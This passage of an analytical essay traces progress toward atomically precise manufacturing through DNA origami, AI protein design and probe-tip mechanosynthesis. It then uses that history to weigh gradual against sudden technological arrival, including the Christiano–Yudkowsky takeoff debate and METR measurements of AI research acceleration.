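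Each of the 400 cubes weighs about 5 million daltons, almost the same as a single origami from 2006, so the gain in mass comes entirely from joining more origamis of the old size. A gram still takes more than 10¹⁷ folded origamis, whether or not they are joined in groups of 400.

### Use

When the 2017 papers appeared, Hao Yan, a chemist at Arizona State, thought they would give people "some hope that you could use this for real applications." So far, the main customers have been other laboratories. The German company GATTAquant sells "nanorulers", which are DNA origami structures with fluorescent dyes attached at known distances from each other. Microscopists use them to test the resolution of their instruments.

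Much of the medical work is still experimental. Shih's group has a cancer vaccine project, DoriVac, which uses an origami block to hold vaccine components at fixed distances. In *Fine tuning of CpG spacing with DNA origami for improved cancer vaccination*, Zeng, Young and colleagues (2024) varied the spacing of an immune-stimulating molecule on the block and found that 3.5 nanometres produced the most useful response. They also tested the vaccine against tumours in mice. DoriVac is an example of a use that needs nanometre precision but nothing finer.

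A 2026 perspective article in the journal *JACS Au* reviewed the barriers to wider use. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) summarises them as stability, scalability, biosafety, manufacturing and immunogenicity, which is the risk that the immune system will react to the structure. Scalability and manufacturing were still on the list nine years after the bioreactor experiment.

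Electronics is at an earlier stage. The Arizona State group and Emory University attached carbon nanotubes to DNA cubes to make a three-dimensional nanotube junction. The group also rearranged finished structures by adding "invader" cubes that displaced some of the originals, and changed the pose of a "dancing robot" this way. Zhang (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, points out that the robot is only a model and the junction is not yet a complete electronic device.

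### Proteins designed with AI

AI has largely solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold, which held back Drexler's 1981 plan. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) described a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The system's typical error in backbone position was about 0.1 nanometres on test proteins whose structures its makers had not seen.

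Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction, since it starts with a structure and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model trained to turn randomly arranged protein fragments into a plausible backbone, step by step. A second program proposes amino acid sequences for that backbone, and AlphaFold predicts whether each sequence will fold into it. The team designed proteins to bind to five chosen targets, and about 19 per cent of the designs they tested did so, roughly a hundred times the success rate of earlier methods. Researchers can therefore order a hundred or so candidates and expect several to work.

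Designed proteins have also gone further than origami in medicine. In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that displays pieces of the virus on a designed protein particle. Its designers used software that predates the AI methods. These proteins bind, fold and assemble, but none of them holds a reactive molecule over a workpiece and bonds it at a programmed position, which is what Drexler wanted protein machines to do.

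In March 2024 Drexler returned to the subject in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. The essay, which does not mention DNA, describes decades of disappointing progress followed by an AI breakthrough in protein design that unblocked further progress.

This fits the 1981 plan better than the 2013 one. Drexler and Pamlin praised DNA origami and other advances in 2013, but the 2024 essay describes the decades that produced them as disappointing. Drexler could reply that the parts had improved but nobody was combining them into systems, which was also a complaint in 2013. That would make the two accounts consistent, but it would not explain why DNA origami, once central to the argument, has dropped out of it.

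In 2013 the main obstacles were thought to be misdirected funding and a lack of coordination. The AI tools removed a technical obstacle, and biologists and AI researchers developed them for their own purposes, without an APM programme. This supports Richard Jones's view that progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard. It leaves open whether the later stages, in which many parts must work together, will need coordination.

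### Placing atoms with probe tips

The "hard" route also advanced, mostly through CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The company is a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company and also receives money from the Canadian government. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that its authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had spent more than two decades on the theory of building this way.

The metal tip of an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope is poorly suited to controlled chemistry because the exact arrangement of its atoms is usually unknown. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses the usual setup. Its probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, on which structures are built, and tall, identical molecules are scattered over a second piece of silicon below. Each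 molecule acts both as a tip that images the crystal and as a tool. A voltage pulse removes the molecule's protective iodine atom and exposes a highly reactive carbon. The operators then switch off the voltage, lower the crystal onto the molecule in steps of 0.05 nanometres, and pull back. They repeat this, taking a new image after each attempt, until an image shows a change.

In that first paper, published in December 2025, the molecules only removed atoms, pulling single hydrogen atoms off the crystal in 27 of 28 trials. Within months, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) also added atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, they removed two hydrogen atoms to prepare a site, then placed a unit of two carbon atoms there. They arranged nine such units, or 18 carbon atoms, in an X and lengthened some units into chains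 of four. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Add two carbons to a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Add a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Lengthen one pair to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
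| Lengthen the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Add two carbons to bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| The same, warmer | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

On bare silicon, the first tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. This unpredictability limited planned sequences to about five steps. Blue and colleagues then shortened the molecule's legs and put a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that held the carbon unit. The stronger bond no longer broke, so the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, though that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2 per cent. The team used the tool to cut an L-shaped trench of about ten atoms. CBN wants to commercialise the method and treats the underlying data as proprietary, which makes outside checks harder.

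AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that automates much of the labour involved. One AI model finds molecules on a copper surface, and another, which learned by trial and error, pushes them to their targets. The system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb whose electrons behaved like those in graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. This took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or some 24 moves per molecule, and a person still had to repair the tip occasionally. The system slides molecules already on the surface, whereas CBN's method forms new bonds.

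### What still separates this from APM

The probe-tip route falls furthest short on speed. Oak Ridge's system takes about a minute per move and finishes one or two molecules an hour. Even if every move succeeded and placed one atom, building a single 2006 origami, with its half a million atoms, would take almost a year. Rothemund's strands formed 50 billion origamis in under two hours. APM would need both the parallelism of his method and the control of CBN's, and nobody has yet combined them.

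Errors also accumulate. Multiplying CBN's success rates for the four steps that build two adjacent four-carbon chains gives about a 70 per cent chance of getting all four right. At 97 per cent per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is about one in 17 trillion. For an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, the failure rate per step would have to be below one in a million. A higher failure rate would be tolerable if errors could be corrected, and Blue and colleagues have shown a first example of correction by removing a stray silicon atom from the building site. They currently do this by hand, in a vacuum and at −196 °C or colder.

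DNA has the opposite limits. It works in water and in parallel, but its products are made mainly of DNA, with other components attached, and its frames are too soft for the precise positioning that *Nanosystems* required. Drexler's route would use soft machines to build stiffer ones, but no group has demonstrated this with DNA or protein, so Jones's doubt remains unresolved.

The last of the four levels, arrays of machines that make products of everyday size, exists only in theory. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group founded by Freitas and Merkle, the first comprehensive account of an experimental path to such a factory appeared in 2025.

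## What the case implies about gradual and sudden arrival

A technology arrives gradually if its effects grow in steps that leave people time to respond, and suddenly if its effects jump within a short period. APM has not arrived yet, so its history is consistent with several views of how it might arrive. A long and visible development may give people plenty of warning. Steady progress may look sudden to people who did not follow it. Or gradual progress in the component technologies may end in a jump, once the technology is good enough to help build its successor.

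### Three views of how APM would arrive

Some analysts of nanotechnology strategy expect many years of clear warning before APM arrives. It is such a large engineering problem that it would probably occupy many companies and university laboratories, as AI does today. Even a secret programme would leave traces, because the relevant scientists would suddenly stop publishing. On this view, detailed planning can wait as long as somebody watches the field. The warning could be shorter mainly if the probe-tip route turns out to be much easier than it looks, or if AI speeds up the research.

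The economist Robin Hanson also expected slow progress. In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), he guessed that researchers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that one to three centuries remained, though at a constant pace his percentages give about 60 to 240 years. There is no agreed way to measure the distance to APM, so the percentages are little more than impressions. One reader replied that Hanson's estimate was reasonable if human minds did all the work, but that advanced machine intelligence could speed up progress.

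Drexler's 2013 account, in which people looked for progress under the wrong label, supports the view that how sudden a change seems depends on the observer. DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a similar case. Most of the public first heard of it around the time it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. But its makers had combined techniques that researchers had already published, and they could track its improvement.

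However, following one field closely is not always enough. The AI methods that transformed protein design came largely from outside nanotechnology, so even a careful reader of the DNA literature could have missed them.

Drexler also expected progress to accelerate near the end. *Radical Abundance* describes an "accelerating upward spiral of capabilities" in which each generation of APM helps to make the next. Competitors usually reach a new military technology years apart. Drexler warned that with APM, a gap of months or less could produce a radical imbalance of power, because the leader could develop and scale up so quickly. In its 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Open Philanthropy judged that APM would probably make new weapons easier to develop, and that a very small manufacturing base could then produce them quickly and cheaply.

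Hanson objected that Drexler had argued carefully that APM is possible, but that his only argument for its sudden arrival was that a finished system could do many things quickly. Jet aircraft can circle the world quickly, but this did not mean that the first country with any industry could take over the world. The objection is good because fast production does not imply fast development. A factory that builds a car in a minute may have taken a century to invent. Drexler's spiral also requires each generation of machines to greatly shorten the work of developing the next.

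### How steady progress can end in a jump

A calculation shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose the first generation of machines takes ten years to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20 years. The first two generations take 15 years, and all the others fit into the remaining five. If each generation instead takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the limit is 100 years, and the third and later generations take up 81 of them. In general, if the first generation takes *T* years and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, the limit is *T*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1, and there is no acceleration when *r* is 1.

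DNA origami cannot be used to estimate *r*, because one origami does not help to build the next. Better software and cheaper staples have made the work easier, but chemists and ordinary laboratory machines still do it. The size record shows no self-reinforcing growth either, since growth slowed sharply after 2017.

A jump can also happen without any feedback. Suppose a product takes 1,000 steps to make and a single mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the product succeeds with probability *p*<sup>1,000</sup>.

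| Reliability per step | Average mistakes per product | Products with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe DNA origami, which can tolerate some missing or damaged staples. An engineer who counts mistakes sees two tenfold reductions, while a customer sees the share of products that work rise from almost none to more than a third, and then to nearly all.

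How sudden this change is depends on how long each improvement takes. If a tenfold reduction in mistakes takes ten years, the whole change takes twenty, and anyone who measures the error rate can see it coming. Error correction also makes the threshold less sharp, because a mistake no longer ruins the product. The example therefore gives some support to both the early-warning view and the inattention view, since there is a warning but people who don't measure the error rate will miss it.

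### The objection that APM has not arrived

All of this concerns a technology that does not exist. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018), a study of APM's possible effects on society, stated that APM may not be feasible. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still placed its development in the early stages, with applications mostly in specialised fields and no unified discipline. The paper added that older, speculative papers often dominate the literature.

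Forty years of improving parts is what one would expect to see whether APM arrives gradually, arrives suddenly or never arrives. The record therefore does little to favour any of these outcomes over the others. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use APM as evidence about gradual or sudden arrival.

The best reply is that DNA origami has already arrived, so it can serve as a small completed case. Its technical capability rose quickly with Rothemund's 2006 paper, but its effects outside the laboratory grew slowly, and twenty years later most customers are still researchers. A rapid gain in capability can evidently precede a long period of modest effects. This reply is limited, however, because DNA origami does not build its own successors and so cannot be used to test Drexler's spiral.

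Technologies that have fully arrived provide broader evidence. In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a study of sudden jumps in past technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Ten jumps clearly exceeded a century of progress on at least one measure. They included the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

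Very large jumps are therefore possible, but the investigation does not show how common they are. AI Impacts chose trends in which it suspected a jump, so jumps are probably more common in its sample than in technology generally. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure used. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

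### From nanotechnology to AI

Nobody appears to have published a full argument from DNA nanotechnology to AI. Drexler is the most likely person to have made one, since he has worked on both subjects. In a 2018 talk in London, he remarked that for years people could discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that the reverse had since become true. He expected AI to take over AI research one narrow task at a time, so that AI progress would accelerate without any single system redesigning itself. He thought this "can happen incrementally," but he based that view on how laboratories were already developing AI, not on DNA nanotechnology.

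The argument for sudden arrival therefore has to be assembled from three separate premises. Parts can improve for decades without forming a working whole, outsiders may watch the wrong signals, and a technology that helps to build its successor may speed up near the end. The APM case illustrates the first two premises but provides no evidence for the third, which matters most for AI.

That third premise was central to a long dispute between two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, about the speed of "takeoff", the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about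 24 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would require world output to grow far faster than it ever has.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Companies will use the mediocre version because it is profitable, so it will affect the economy before the excellent version exists. Yudkowsky thought that a critical threshold could make earlier trends a poor guide to what follows. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where a reaction dies away if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, but grows by itself if the average rises slightly above one. A small change in the pile can therefore have a large effect, although a physicist who knows the average can predict when this will happen.

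World output has not doubled within any four-year period, so nobody can yet settle the dispute using Christiano's test. Evidence about AI's abilities and its role in research is now much better.

### AI progress that people measured and still underestimated

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year (*METR time horizons now 10x year*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

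METR's chart looks like a smooth exponential curve partly because of the choice of measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Equal steps on the chart do not always represent equal technical progress.

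The chart also does not cover every kind of work equally well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that gains have been greatest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times longer than Google's. This comparison is a reason to be careful about predicting economic effects from a benchmark, but it does not mean the measured progress was unreal.

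Forecasters mostly underestimated that progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

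The largest error concerned open mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027.

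Todd traced his early errors partly to misreading the trend. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so his forecasts fell about halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent as small. On a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, and it can be the start of a rapid climb. Similarly, in the table of 1,000 steps, a large improvement in reliability at first produces very few working products.

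There were exceptions to the general underestimate. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted very fast progress toward superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. People can also overcorrect. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote in early 2026 that an end-of-year horizon of only 24 hours was no longer very plausible, and guessed that it would exceed 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was much closer to 24 hours than to 100, although it came from a different set of tasks.

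Drexler's explanation of why people missed progress toward APM fits AI poorly. AI researchers tracked their progress with public tests and the press covered it constantly, yet most forecasters still underestimated it. Watching the right research was not enough, because people also had to judge whether the trend would continue. Forecasters were more accurate about wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. As with DNA origami, capability has so far advanced much faster than its economic effects.

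### Is AI already building its successor?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on feedback. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The range of uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

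Faster progress does not by itself imply an explosive takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI must provide more research labour, the extra labour must increase the total research effort, and the extra effort must produce still more capable AI. Davidson considers the first link much stronger than he used to. The second is less certain because researchers also need computing power for experiments, which labour cannot fully replace. A doubling of speed rules out the view that limited computing power prevents any large gain, but a shortage of it could still slow progress later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

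This evidence fits Christiano's prediction that moderately useful self-improvement would come before the extreme kind, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, because the threshold he predicts could still lie ahead. It also weakens the hope that a long development will always be visible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. CBN also keeps the data behind its atom-placing method private. As a technology becomes more valuable, its developers have more reason to hide the details that would give the clearest warning.

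### Where the two cases differ

The most obvious difference between APM and AI is money. Open Philanthropy found that nobody was running a focused programme on APM in 2015. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Investors can see that a slightly better AI model is worth buying, whereas the first steps toward APM have few commercial uses. This makes a long pause more likely in APM than in AI.

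AI development also has two kinds of feedback that DNA nanotechnology mostly lacks. AI models help build later models, and computers can automatically grade much of the work the models train on, such as programs and mathematical proofs. Somebody usually has to make a DNA structure and put it under a microscope to find out whether it has formed correctly.

AI and APM also differ in how well progress can be measured. METR's time horizon is imperfect, but researchers can use it to compare AI models and notice when the trend changes. APM has no equivalent. A heavier DNA structure may be no closer to a machine that places reactive molecules, so the size record is a poor measure of the remaining distance. A better test would measure how many different bonds a machine can form under programmed control, how reliably and how fast.

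Finally, APM depends much more on physical experiments than AI research does. AI research needs chips and electricity, but most of its experiments run as software. DNA researchers must synthesise strands, fold them and inspect the result, and CBN's operators work one molecule at a time in extreme cold. AI can shorten the design stage, but it doesn't remove this work. Even with RFdiffusion, researchers had to make the proteins to find out which ones bound their targets.
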